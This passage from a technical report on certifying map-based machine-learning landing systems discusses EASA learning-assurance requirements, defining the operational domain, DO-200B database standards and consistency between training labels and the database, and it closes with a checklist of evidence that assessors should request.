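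Some of this guidance's general demands apply to runway maps, though none of it is specific to them. In a September 2026 summary, EASA lists performance monitoring, robustness testing and configuration control among the evidence it expects, all within the system's declared operational domain, the set of conditions in which the system is meant to work. According to Stefani (2026), the applicant must show that testing covers the whole domain. Developers have had no further guidance on how to define that domain, so *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner and Christensen, 2026) proposes tables for defining it.

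For a system that uses a map, the domain should include the condition of the data as well as weather and light. Relevant limits include the age and accuracy of the runway record and the size of the error in the aircraft's predicted position. If the network receives the map as an input, the domain also includes wrong and missing maps.

EASA's framework also covers safety risk mitigation, which adds protection where the evidence for the network is not sufficient by itself. A GNSS comparison or corner test could provide some of that protection. But a builder who uses either check to justify a weaker network has to show that the check catches that network's actual errors, and judging by the table of faults, it often will not.

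Neither of the two relevant sets of rules fully covers external data. DO-200B covers the runway database, while machine-learning guidance concentrates on the data used to train and test the network. Balduzzi and colleagues suggest using DO-200B as a starting point for training data as well. That would help with traceability, but somebody still has to check that the training labels and the runway width in the database are based on the same runway edges, because each could pass its own audit even if they don't match.

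### Evidence to request

An assessor who receives a safety case for a map-based landing system should ask for:

- A list of every input to the guidance and to each check, traced back to the receiver, inertial unit, database record and original survey. Any input that appears twice needs an explanation of what happens when it is wrong.
- The expected spread and alarm threshold of each comparison at several distances, with measured rates of false alarms and missed errors from flights to held-out airports.
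- Proof that the reference position does not include camera measurements.
- Results from deliberately introducing every fault in the table above, including a GNSS offset equal to the spacing of two parallel runways. The results should distinguish an alarm from a silent loss of detection.
- Recordings of every approach on which the system failed or gave no guidance. Balduzzi and colleagues' two accounts of the failures at Vero Beach show why a written summary is not enough.
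- One definition of the runway's edges and threshold, used in the training labels, the database specification and the corner test.
- The severity and assurance level of runway selection and false detection, assessed separately from loss of detection, and for the worst visibility in which the system may operate.
- The source of each failure probability, particularly for network errors and database errors, and the calculation with a realistic share of common-cause failures.
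- The exact versions of the network, database format and thresholds that were tested together, and the changes that would require a new test.
- The airline's procedure for collecting disagreements between camera and map, including who can block a runway and how long that takes.
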